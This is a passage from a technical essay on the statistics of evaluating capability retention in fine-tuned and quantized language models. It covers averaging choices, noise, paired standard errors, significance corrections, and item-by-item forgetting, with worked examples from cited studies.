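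Reporting the largest loss on any benchmark helps reveal damage confined to a few abilities, but the largest of many losses is partly due to chance. If 12 independent score changes varied randomly around zero with a standard deviation of two points, the largest drop would average about 3.3 points. With more benchmarks, that average would be higher.

For most retention tests, the best summary is the family mean and the largest loss on any single benchmark. The mean reflects the total damage, and the largest loss shows whether that damage is concentrated.

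None of these rules can correct for differences between experiments. Jiang and colleagues also tested Replay and MoELoRA on LLaVA-v1.5, using eleven of the same benchmarks and replacing OCRBench with OCR-VQA, another test of reading text in images. On the eleven shared benchmarks, the Replay scores are identical to the earlier ones apart from the rescaling of MME, but the MoELoRA scores differ. On MIA-Bench, MoELoRA scores 35.03 instead of 64.97, presumably because of a different training run or setup. With these scores, the mean relative loss is 8.5% for Replay and 12.1% for MoELoRA, and the medians are 3.8% and 8.8%, so MoELoRA no longer has the lower median loss. An evaluator choosing between the two methods would learn more from repeating the training than from debating which average to use.

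### How an average hides losses

Two models can have the same average score but very different damage. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the base model averaged 46.74 over the twelve benchmarks. The average fell to 33.47 with ordinary LoRA and to 33.02 with SEFE, a training method meant to protect answer style and knowledge separately. Judged by these averages, the two modified models seem equally damaged.

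| Benchmark | Base | LoRA | SEFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (divided by 28) | 66.63 | 44.06 | 17.27 |
| POPE | 86.87 | 73.97 | 50.61 |
| MIA-Bench | 66.33 | 29.66 | 42.90 |
| MMMU | 28.60 | 21.40 | 31.00 |
| SEED-Bench-2-Plus | 38.78 | 30.22 | 39.00 |

SEFE's MME score is below 25, the score for always answering "yes", which suggests that many of its answers were unusable or wrong. On MMMU and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which are mostly multiple-choice, it did slightly better than the base model. LoRA is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a model to answer yes/no questions about pictures, and SEFE is better for someone who needs it to read charts. Neither person could tell this from the 0.45-point difference between the averages.

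This kind of cancellation is common. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) cites an experiment in which Wu and colleagues compared three ways of combining the abilities of several specialised models in one model. The methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but their scores on single benchmarks differed by up to 8.6 points.

Domingues and colleagues found something similar for misbehaviour. Across 104 fine-tuned models, they compared a single misalignment rate, based on eight widely used open-ended questions, with separate measurements of eight behaviours. The single rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. For retention, this suggests that an average can be adequate for ranking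 many versions of a model by total damage but inadequate for deciding whether one of them is fit for a particular use.

Some summary scores also offset losses with success at the new task. Jiang and colleagues define a harmonised adaptation-retention score for this purpose. Its retention part, R, is the modified model's mean general score as a percentage of the base model's. Its adaptation part, A, is the share of the modified model's score on the new facts that it gained through training, also as a percentage. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

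2 × A × R / (A + R)

A harmonic mean is low if either part is low, so a model can't score well by learning nothing or by forgetting everything. Between those extremes, more learning can offset more forgetting. The standard version of KORE, the method the researchers propose, has a combined score of 82.8 and Replay has 66.0, even though KORE lost 14.4% of the general score and Replay lost only 8.0%. The combined score may be the right way to choose a training method when the new facts matter a lot, but it doesn't measure retention and shouldn't replace R.

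### Severity bands

Labels can also make losses on different scales comparable. CapTrack's bands run from "none", for a relative loss below 1%, to "catastrophic", for one above 20%. Thede and colleagues use them to make the results for 52 metrics easier to read, and keep the exact values for their statistical analyses. Fixed cut-offs also prevent an evaluator from calling the same loss minor in one model and major in another.

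Because the bands use relative change, they treat a score of zero, rather than chance level, as a total loss of ability. On a four-option test, a model that loses all its ability still scores about 25%. This drop counts as catastrophic only if the model started above 31.25%, because 25 is 80% of 31.25. LLaVA-v1.5 started at only 28.6 on MMMU, so its fall to chance level after full fine-tuning would count as "major" (10–20%). For a fall to chance level to count as catastrophic, the starting score has to be above 62.5% on a two-option test and above 1,312.5 on the MME total.

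The bands can also be too sensitive. MathVision has 3,040 questions, and 1% of LLaVA-v1.5's score is four of them, so five fewer correct answers would move the result from "none" to "minor".

Thresholds in the benchmark's own units avoid some of these problems. Domingues and colleagues, for example, set a five-point limit on the loss of general ability. Two of their eight models exceeded it on average over the 13 datasets. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points and Gemma-3-4B lost 5.9. But one limit in points doesn't suit every scale. Five points is a fifteenth of the distance between chance and a perfect score on a four-option test, and a tenth on a two-option test.

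A better threshold is based on how the model will be used. A developer of a tutoring system might decide that losing three points on GSM8K would make the model unacceptable, while a 30% cut in the length of replies would be welcome. Setting such limits for every benchmark takes work and judgement, so general-purpose bands still make sense for a first look at a large battery. For the few benchmarks on which the model's release depends, the evaluator should set a specific limit before running the tests.

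### What to print beside a single number

A combined score is acceptable as a summary if readers can also see what went into it. At a minimum, they need the rule for combining the scores, the number of benchmarks that fell and rose, and the largest loss with its raw scores. For MoELoRA, that could be:

*Mean relative loss 8.3% over 12 benchmarks (median 2.7%). Eleven scores fell and one rose. Largest losses: OCRBench, from 30.8 to 20.1, and MMDU, from 26.4 to 18.7.*

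This takes little more space than the 8.3% alone, and it warns anyone who wants to use the model for reading documents.

The full table should give each benchmark's scores before and after the modification in their original units, along with the score expected from random guessing and the maximum score. For MME, it should also state whether the score is for perception only or the total. Readers can then calculate any of the conversions. If one model has no score on a benchmark, the evaluator should leave that benchmark out of every model's average so that the averages cover the same tests.

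## Is a drop larger than the benchmark's own noise?

An unmodified model tested twice would rarely get exactly the same score. The second test might use different questions of the same kind, or the model might answer the same questions differently. A drop after a modification is evidence of damage only if it is larger than this variation, or noise.

### Data noise and prediction noise

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes data noise from prediction noise. Data noise comes from testing on these particular questions rather than others like them. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question from run to run.

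Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true/false questions right, model B gets 52, and both give the same answers on every run, so there is no prediction noise. Each model's number of right answers would still typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so B's lead of two is very weak evidence that B is better.

The variances of the two kinds of noise add up:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

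For questions marked right or wrong, let p be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly, and m the average of p over all questions. Then, per question:

- data variance = average of (p − m)²
- prediction variance = average of p(1 − p)
- total variance = m(1 − m)

If a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half, m is 0.7. The data variance is 0.04, the prediction variance is 0.17, and the total is 0.21. Adding questions reduces both kinds of noise in the average score. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise.

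Evaluators sometimes try to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and may only turn prediction noise into data noise. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Averaging many answers to each question at the original temperature would reduce the total towards 1/12.

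Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, fit this account. Prediction noise was higher and data noise was lower at a temperature of 0.8 than at 0.2, but total noise was about the same.

### Noise that a longer test doesn't reduce

Randomness in the model's word choice affects each question separately, so its effects partly cancel over a long test. Other factors can push many answers in the same direction, such as the wording of the prompt, the program that extracts the answer from the reply, the numerical precision, and the random seed used in training. A benchmark with ten times as many questions would give a more precise score for one combination of these factors, but it wouldn't show how much the score depends on them.

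In *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to plan the use of industrial software tools without a description of the tools in the prompt, and checked general ability with 100 multiple-choice questions. Numerical precision made a small difference to the score of the unmodified Gemma 4 E4B, which got 84 right at 16-bit and 87 right at 8-bit.

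Software versions can also affect scores. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, re-evaluated Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model that predicts people's choices in psychological experiments, using newer versions of several core software packages than its developers had used. Across 46 experiments, the median prediction error rose by only 0.006, but on one experiment the error rose from 0.38 to 0.49, where random guessing gives 0.69. They couldn't trace the differences to any single package. Running the base and modified models on the same machine with the same software avoids the problem.

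The training seed determines, among other things, the order in which the model sees its examples. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds will differ, and measuring by how much takes more than one training run. Shemla and colleagues trained Gemma twice with the same settings and had a judge grade each model's plans for 30 tasks on a scale of 1 to 5. The average grades were 3.60 and 3.88. They also compared four sizes of LoRA update, whose average grades ranged from 3.77 to 3.88. The gap between the first two runs was more than twice that range, so the experiment can't show which size is best.

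Wang also compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the factual test labelled nq, these pairs showed more statistically significant differences than the noise within the test would explain, but on HellaSwag they showed fewer. The effect of the seed therefore has to be measured for each benchmark.

The direct solution is to repeat the fine-tuning. If three runs lose 1, 3 and 5 points on a benchmark, the mean loss is 3 points and the standard deviation is 2. The standard error of the mean is 2/√3, or about 1.2 points. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors each way, from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. Three runs are enough to reveal an unstable training method but give only a rough estimate of its average effect.

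### The standard error of a score and of a drop

A question marked 1 or 0 has a variance of m(1 − m). The variance of an average over n independent questions is n times smaller, and its square root is the standard error:

standard error of an accuracy = √(m(1 − m) / n)

For Gemma's 84% on 100 questions, the formula gives a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. This includes both data noise and prediction noise when the model answers each question once, but not variation from the training seed or the prompt.

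If the base and modified models had taken separate tests, the variances of their scores would add:

unpaired standard error of the drop = √(SE(base)² + SE(modified)²)

In a retention evaluation, both models answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. An unpaired analysis allows for the possibility that one model had an easier test, which can't have happened here. A paired comparison avoids this by working with the difference on each question. The difference is 1 for a forgotten item, −1 for a gained item and 0 for everything else. If f is the share of forgotten items and g the share of gained items, the average difference is f − g and the average squared difference is f + g. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

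paired standard error of the drop = √((f + g − (f − g)²) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured drop.

### Twenty-one forgotten, four gained

After the tool training, Gemma's score on the 100 general questions fell from 84 to 67. Shemla and colleagues report that it missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered four it had previously missed. These counts are enough to calculate both standard errors.

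| | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 6.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Drop divided by standard error | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| 95% interval for the drop | 5.3 to 28.7 points | 7.8 to 26.2 points |

An exact sign test, which leaves out the 75 questions on which nothing changed, leads to the same conclusion. If the training had no overall effect, each of the other 25 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 4, in either direction, would be 0.0009. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05.

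The drop is therefore very unlikely to be noise from the questions or the sampling of answers. Its size is much less certain, since a loss of anywhere from 8 to 26 points would fit the data. The test would also have missed moderate damage, because with the same standard error, a drop of less than about nine points would not have been significant.

The sign test sets a minimum significant change for any benchmark marked right or wrong. If a modified model gets five questions wrong that the original got right, and gains none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06. With six lost and none gained, it is 0.03. A net change of fewer than six answers can therefore never be significant at the 5% level, however many questions the benchmark has.

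Some of the study's finer conclusions fall below this minimum. With a smaller LoRA update, Gemma scored 69 instead of 67, a difference of two questions, which Shemla and colleagues present as a trade-off between learning the tools and keeping general ability. They also describe the other model, Qwen3-4B, as especially damaged in logical reasoning, where its score fell from 75% to 25%. The 40 MMLU questions covered five subjects, apparently with eight questions each, so the score fell from six right answers to two. Qwen3-4B's overall fall from 75 to 46 is far too large to dismiss, but the ranking of subjects within it is mostly guesswork.

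### How much pairing and averaging help

Wang shows what an evaluator can gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, by having each model answer every problem many times and averaging the results. The two models in this case score about 50%.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 6 points | 11 points |
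| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer each | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing mainly reduces data noise and averaging reduces prediction noise, so neither method helps much alone. Together they make the test several times as sensitive without requiring any new benchmark problems.

Wang concludes from over 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, the ratio was about a sixth for two versions of a model trained from the same checkpoint. Retention evaluations also compare closely related models, so collecting repeated answers to each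 question may help more than adding questions.

Each additional answer per question reduces the noise by less than the one before. In Miller's example with evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question cut the variance of one model's score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds, because repetition doesn't reduce the data noise. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, the evaluator can avoid sampling altogether by using the probability the model gives to the correct option as the score for each question.

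Averaging can also make a trivial change statistically significant. With enough answers per question, an evaluator could show with high confidence that a model's chance of answering each question correctly fell from 61% to 60%. Statistical significance doesn't settle whether such a loss matters, so the evaluator should set a non-inferiority margin, the largest acceptable loss, before testing.

Many papers publish only average scores, so readers can't calculate a paired standard error. Wang gives a rule of thumb for estimating it. On most benchmarks, the paired variance for two models with similar scores is close to m(1 − m), the variance of one model's score. The paired standard error is then about √(m(1 − m)/n), smaller than the unpaired one by a factor of about 1.4.

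This rule helps interpret InternVL2.5's 1.5-point drop on MMMU in *MMKU-Bench*. If the researchers used MMMU's 900-question validation set, the rule gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the drop is well within the noise. The rule is less accurate near chance level and for systems that always repeat their answers, and Wang checked it only on tests with right and wrong answers. A fine-tuned model may also resemble its base more closely than most of the pairs in the study resemble each other, in which case the true standard error could be smaller.

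### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and MGSM repeats each mathematics problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

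Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For a single score, the corrected variance is

SE(ordinary)² + (1/n²) × sum of (s − m)(t − m)

where s and t are the scores on two different questions from the same group, and the sum covers all such pairs in both orders. If the scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the correction does nothing. If they always agree, each group counts as one question.

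Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Variance is inversely proportional to the number of questions, so a ratio of 1.88 means that MGSM's 2,500 questions give only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. DROP's 9,622 give about as much as 1,030. The ratio for RACE-H shows that the correction can also be small, so its size has to be calculated from the data.

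For a drop between two models, the evaluator applies the correction to the score differences on each question. The evaluator subtracts the average difference across all questions from each question's difference, then adds up the results within each group. The next step is to square each group's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n. HallusionBench also needs this correction because it asks several questions about many of its images.

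### How few answers can move an MME score

MME also groups its questions, with two for each picture. Since a subtask score is accuracy plus accuracy+, a picture scores 200 points if the model gets both questions right, 50 if it gets one right and 0 if it gets neither. The subtask score is the average over its pictures. Fu and colleagues, who built MME, give the number of pictures in each subtask, so we can work out how much one more wrong answer lowers the score.

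| Perception subtask | Pictures | Points lost if both answers were right before | Points lost if only one was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, count, position, colour (each) | 30 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| Reading text | 20 | 7.50 | 2.50 |
| Posters | 147 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| Celebrities | 170 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Scenes, landmarks, artworks (each) | 200 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A difference of 20 points on the perception score may therefore come from only four answers.

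The evaluator can calculate the standard error of the drop by bootstrapping, which imitates drawing a new test. The evaluator draws pictures from each subtask at random and with replacement, as many as the subtask contains, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate both models' scores on this set and record the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the differences is the standard error of the drop.

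The evaluator has to sample whole pictures, keeping each picture's two questions and both models' answers together, because accuracy+ is not defined for a single question and answers about the same picture tend to be right or wrong together. The evaluator also has to sample within each subtask, because a picture from a small subtask carries more weight than one from a large subtask.

The published accuracies are enough to estimate the standard error of a single model's score. The LLaVA model that Fu and colleagues tested scored 1,531 for perception, and the spread of its picture scores gives a standard error of about 31 points. Treating the score as a simple percentage of about 2,100 independent questions would give only 18 points. The five smallest subtasks contain 13% of the pictures but account for 86% of the variance, so adding pictures there would reduce the standard error most.

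With these subtask sizes, the standard error of a difference between two perception scores can't exceed about 65 points, even if we treat the scores as independent. InternVL2.5's drop of 598 points in *MMKU-Bench* is more than nine times as large, assuming its MME score covers only perception. Unlike the drop on MMMU, it can't plausibly be due to the choice of pictures or random variation in the answers.

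Smaller changes on MME are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues tested a method that briefly retrains a model on each picture before it answers, by having it work out how far a copy of the picture has been rotated. The total MME scores of four models rose by 2, 23, 29 and 38 points. They call the improvements consistent but give no error bars, and the 2-point gain could come from a single answer. In their tests of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a LoRA rank of 8 (a medium-sized update) beat ranks of 4 and 16 by 12 and 13 points, and each of those gaps could come from three answers. The method changes each model very little, so the paired noise may be small and some of these differences may be real. Only the models' answers to individual questions could show whether they are.

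### Many benchmarks at once

The best evidence for Liu and colleagues' method is that it raised all 20 scores they report, for four models on five benchmarks. If the method had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of 20 rises would be about one in a million. But they chose the learning rate from three values. If they had done this separately for each result and kept the best score, a method with no effect would beat the base model seven times out of eight, and all 20 scores would rise about 7% of the time. Evaluators should therefore choose settings using different questions from those in the final test.

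A retention battery has a similar problem even if nobody selects anything. Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With k independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 46% for 12 benchmarks and 93% for 52, the number of metrics in CapTrack.

Oh and Gobet fine-tuned eight models on people's choices in psychological experiments and tested each on 32 general tasks, which makes 256 comparisons. Eighty were significant at the 5% level, and they don't mention correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about 13, so most of the 80 probably reflect real changes, but we can't tell which ones. The 30 results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 are the most doubtful, because we would expect about ten in that range by chance.

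The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 12 benchmarks the level falls to 0.0042, so a drop has to exceed 2.9 standard errors instead of 1.96. Gemma's p-value of 0.0009 would pass. For the 32 tasks given to each of Oh and Gobet's models, the level is 0.0016, and at least 40 of the 80 results meet it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits only the expected share of false alarms among the results reported as significant.

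Any correction makes real losses easier to miss, and in a retention evaluation, missing a loss may be worse than raising a false alarm. One compromise is to use the uncorrected results as a screen. The evaluator reruns every benchmark with a suspicious drop, preferably on new questions, and applies the correction to the second set of results. False alarms then add some computing time, but the evaluator retests real losses that the correction might have hidden in the first round.

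Small losses on many benchmarks can also add up to strong evidence. Stouffer's method combines them. For each of k benchmarks, divide the change by its standard error to get z, and then calculate

combined z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

If ten benchmarks each show a drop of one standard error, no single drop is significant, but the combined z is −3.2 and the p-value is below 0.002. Wang recommends equal weights as a starting point and suggests looking at the separate values first. Evaluators can also give more weight to the benchmarks they care about most.

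Since Stouffer's method adds up z values with their signs, gains and losses cancel. Oh and Gobet used it to combine results within groups of tasks. Their largest model, Qwentaur-14B, had these changes on five tests of ethical judgement:

| Test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | +0.04 |
| Deontology | −0.04 |
| Justice | −0.08 |
| Utilitarianism | +0.09 |
| Virtue | −0.05 |

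Every one of these changes has a p-value below 0.001, but the combined result is not significant.

To detect changes in either direction, an evaluator can square the z values and add them. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. If all five p-values are below 0.001, each z is at least 3.29 in size, so the squares add up to at least 54. The probability of getting a sum that large by chance is about one in five billion. The sum shows only that something changed, so it is best reported with Stouffer's result and the separate scores.

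### Running the base model against itself

An evaluator can measure prediction noise directly by running the base model twice and treating the second run as the modified model's. The model is the same in both runs, so every forgotten or gained item is noise.

The number of such items can be large. On a question the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that one run is right and the other wrong is 2p(1 − p). For the earlier example of a model with a 90% chance on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the rest, this chance averages 34%. On 100 questions, we would expect 17 answers to change from right to wrong and 17 from wrong to right, even though the model is the same. The difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

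More than two runs give a better estimate of the noise, particularly if the evaluator keeps the result for every question. With five runs, the evaluator can calculate the variance of the five results on each question and then average over the questions. This is better than taking the standard deviation of the five total scores, which gives a very rough estimate. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the per-question results.

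The repeat run of the base model should use the same settings as the comparison with the modified model. If the two models will run on different machines, the evaluator should run the base model on both. Repeating the run also catches mistakes in the testing software. If the base model scores five points lower the second time on a benchmark of several thousand questions, the two runs probably used different prompts or answer-extraction rules.

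A score can be imprecise even when repeat runs agree, because every run uses the same questions. A model that always repeats its answers has no prediction noise, but its score could still be several points higher or lower on another set of questions. For this reason, Wang criticises evaluations whose error bars come only from repeated runs. Repeat runs also don't measure how much the score would have changed if the model had been modified with a different training seed.

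A repeat run would have been useful for Gemma. Random variation should produce about as many gains as losses, so it is unlikely to explain a split of 21 losses to 4 gains. But it could explain some of the 21 losses, because the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer and might have reached a different answer on another run. We therefore need to adjust the number of forgotten items for chance before treating it as a count of lost abilities.

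## What do item-by-item changes reveal that averages hide?

An average score can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that this matters because facts aren't interchangeable. Learning about one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore compare the answers to each question before and after training:

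| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retained | Forgotten |
| **Wrong before** | Gained | Never acquired |

For N questions, they define

- forgetting: F = forgotten items / N
- backward transfer: BT = gained items / N

The drop in accuracy is F − BT, so equal losses and gains leave the average unchanged.

How much item-by-item changes matter depends on what the questions are meant to measure. Arithmetic problems are a sample from an endless supply, so a model that starts failing ten of them but starts solving ten equally hard ones is about as useful as before. The changes matter more when each question tests a separate fact, or when people have come to rely on the model's answers to a particular kind of question. Harmon and colleagues give legal and medical work as examples.

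### Adjusting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a forgotten item may be a lucky guess that didn't happen again. To allow for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. There is then one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong ones, so with an accuracy of a, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is

x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

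A model that scores 80% on four-option questions has guessed 6.7% of them correctly and knows the other 73.3%. To estimate how many forgotten items come from guessing, they multiply the lucky share before training by the share of wrong answers after it:

F(chance) = (1 − a before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a after)

The estimate for gained items works out the same. They subtract it from F and from BT, and set any negative result to zero.

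A model can only lose abilities it had before training, so forgetting can't exceed its chance-corrected score before training. Backward transfer can't exceed its chance-corrected score after training.

The paper illustrates the adjustment with a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with 10% of items forgotten. It gives the adjusted forgetting as "only about 6%", but the formula subtracts a chance term of 0.067 × 0.30, or 2%, which leaves 8%. The October 2025 preprint has the same formula and mismatch.

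More seriously, the formula removes too little even if its guessing model is right. Suppose an unmodified model with 80% accuracy takes the same test twice, guessing afresh each time on questions it can't answer. Three quarters of its lucky guesses will be wrong the second time, so 5% of all items will look forgotten. The formula subtracts only 0.067 × 0.20, or 1.3%, so 3.7% of items are still wrongly counted as forgotten.

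The error comes from multiplying by the overall share of wrong answers, here 20%. The lucky guesses were on questions the model doesn't know, and it gets 75% of those wrong. If it hasn't learned the answers in the meantime, the expected share of forgotten items from guessing is

(1 − a before) / k

The two formulas agree for a model that guesses everything, but they diverge as accuracy rises.

The adjustment also assumes that guesses are uniform and independent, and both assumptions are doubtful. If the model with 80% accuracy always narrows its guesses to two options, fresh guesses produce 10% forgotten items instead of 5%. But a modified model may repeat many of its base model's guesses, which would produce fewer forgotten items. In the paper's own example, 10% of items are forgotten and accuracy falls by exactly 10 points, so no items are gained, whereas independent guessing would have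 produced about 5% gained items.

### Nearly thirty pairs of models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the versions they were trained from. They report using 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains in the main text, and list 18 datasets in the appendix, six of which contain mathematics problems with written answers. The models generally reasoned before answering, with a sampling temperature of 0.6. The researchers call forgetting low if it is below 10%, moderate if it is between 10% and 20%, and high if it is above 20%.

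These are some of their overall results, adjusted for guessing:

| Modified model | Training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | Instruction tuning | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning training from a pretrained model | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| s1.1 14B | Reasoning training on little data | 5.3% | 7.2% |
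| OpenMath2 8B | Large-scale training on mathematics | 28.8% | 4.2% |

Forgetting was low to moderate for most models, with OpenMath2 among the exceptions. The researchers conclude that common training methods do less damage than earlier work on catastrophic forgetting suggested. Models trained on a narrow subject tended to forget more than those trained on a mixture. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning gave similar results.

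Losses were larger in the groups the paper calls culture and knowledge. Instruction tuning made Llama 3.1 forget 25.3% of the culture items and 20.6% of the knowledge items, compared with 5.9% in science and technology. But the culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and understanding short stories. The results are therefore weak evidence about cultural or factual knowledge in general.

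The largest gains were in mathematics, after reasoning training that started from a pretrained model. With QwQ-32B, 54.8% of the problems with written answers went from wrong to right, and 1.1% went from right to wrong. Some of the gains from such training probably reflect better instruction following.

The ceilings help interpret small losses. OpenMath2 forgot only 1.9% of the written mathematics problems, but its starting model had solved just 3.7%, so it forgot about half of what it could have. But it also gained 14.6%, so it was much better at these problems overall.

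The s1.1 14B model shows how an average can hide changes on individual items. On 19 MMLU subjects, including law, history and philosophy, its chance-corrected score was 78.9% both before and after training (an accuracy of about 84%). Yet after adjustment for guessing, the model had forgotten 5.4% of the items and gained 5.3%.

Harmon and colleagues also tested whether merging could undo forgetting. They took a weighted average of the weights before and after training:

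merged weights = α × weights before + (1 − α) × weights after

Merging a modified model with its starting model didn't reliably help. It brought a marginal improvement for OpenThinker 7B, but merging OpenThinker3 7B often produced a model that repeated words without reaching an answer, and merging Qwen2.5-Coder 7B also did damage. The size of the weight change may explain the difference. The change was 1.8% of the size of the original weights for OpenThinker, about 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the Coder model. Each merge combined only two models, whereas other researchers often combine eight or more, so these results don't rule out merging in general.

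### How much would the base model "forget" by itself?

At a temperature of 0.6, prediction noise alone will make some items look forgotten. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured how often answers change by asking models each question in MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, ten times. They call an answer consistent if at least nine of the ten replies chose the same option. These are their results at a temperature of 0.7:

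| Model | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Questions answered consistently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 52.0% | 0.5 points | 25% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 63.4% | 0.4 points | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-72B Instruct | 82.5% | 0.1 points | 91% |

The average score hardly moved for any of the models, but Llama-3-8B answered only a quarter of the questions consistently. The published figures imply that at least 6% of all items, and possibly more than 15%, would look forgotten between two typical runs of this model. Pinhanez and colleagues had the models choose an option without reasoning first, so the noise in Harmon and colleagues' tests may differ.

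This is a problem for the 15% level at the centre of the "moderate" band. If 12% of items are forgotten after training and 7% are forgotten when the base model simply takes the test again, training accounts for only about 5%, which would count as low. The quantity to report is

excess forgetting = forgotten (base to modified) − forgotten (base to base, second run)

The subtraction is approximate because training can also change how consistently a model answers. An evaluator who runs both models several times can instead look for questions that the original model usually answers correctly and the modified model usually answers incorrectly.

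Harmon and colleagues ran every dataset with at least three random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. Averaging over seeds makes the turnover estimate more precise, but it doesn't remove the noise, because every comparison between two runs contains some. A turnover of 8.2% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points could still be mostly noise.

The paper's appendix includes a check that comes closer. It keeps only the questions that each model got right with both of two seeds or wrong with both, then calculates the share that went from right to wrong. This removes many unstable answers, but not all. In the earlier example, where an unchanged model seems to forget 17% of items between two runs, the check would still give about 8%, when the correct figure is zero.

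The two measures were highly correlated across benchmarks, which Harmon and colleagues take as evidence that the adjusted measure captures real loss of knowledge. The correlation supports their ranking of the benchmarks more than their estimates of how much the models forgot. Noise could contribute to the correlation, since both measures will tend to be higher on tests where the models are unsure.

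They don't report comparing two runs of the same base model. The nearest substitute is INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that they suspect changed little in training. It forgot 1.3% of items and gained 1.4%, so noise seems small for a strong model of this size, and OpenMath2's 28.8% forgetting is far too large to be noise alone. For the smaller models with 5% to 10% forgetting, we can't tell how much is real.

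Noise may also partly explain why larger models appear to forget less. In the s1.1 models, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion, but gains also fell, from 9.1% to 7.2% and 6.2%. Pinhanez and colleagues' results suggest that larger models answer more consistently. If so, both rates would fall even if training did the same damage to every model.

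### Answers that flip after compression

Compression provides a second and in some ways simpler line of evidence, because it isn't meant to teach the model anything. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families with quantized versions, which store their weights less precisely. Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy generally changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When the average is stable, about half of these flips are losses.

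Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between losses and gains under compression by the margin, the gap in probability between the model's most probable option and the next. Wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. This offsets the fact that, on a four-option test, any change to a right answer is a loss, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer is a gain. On MMLU, one form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of Llama2-70B's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

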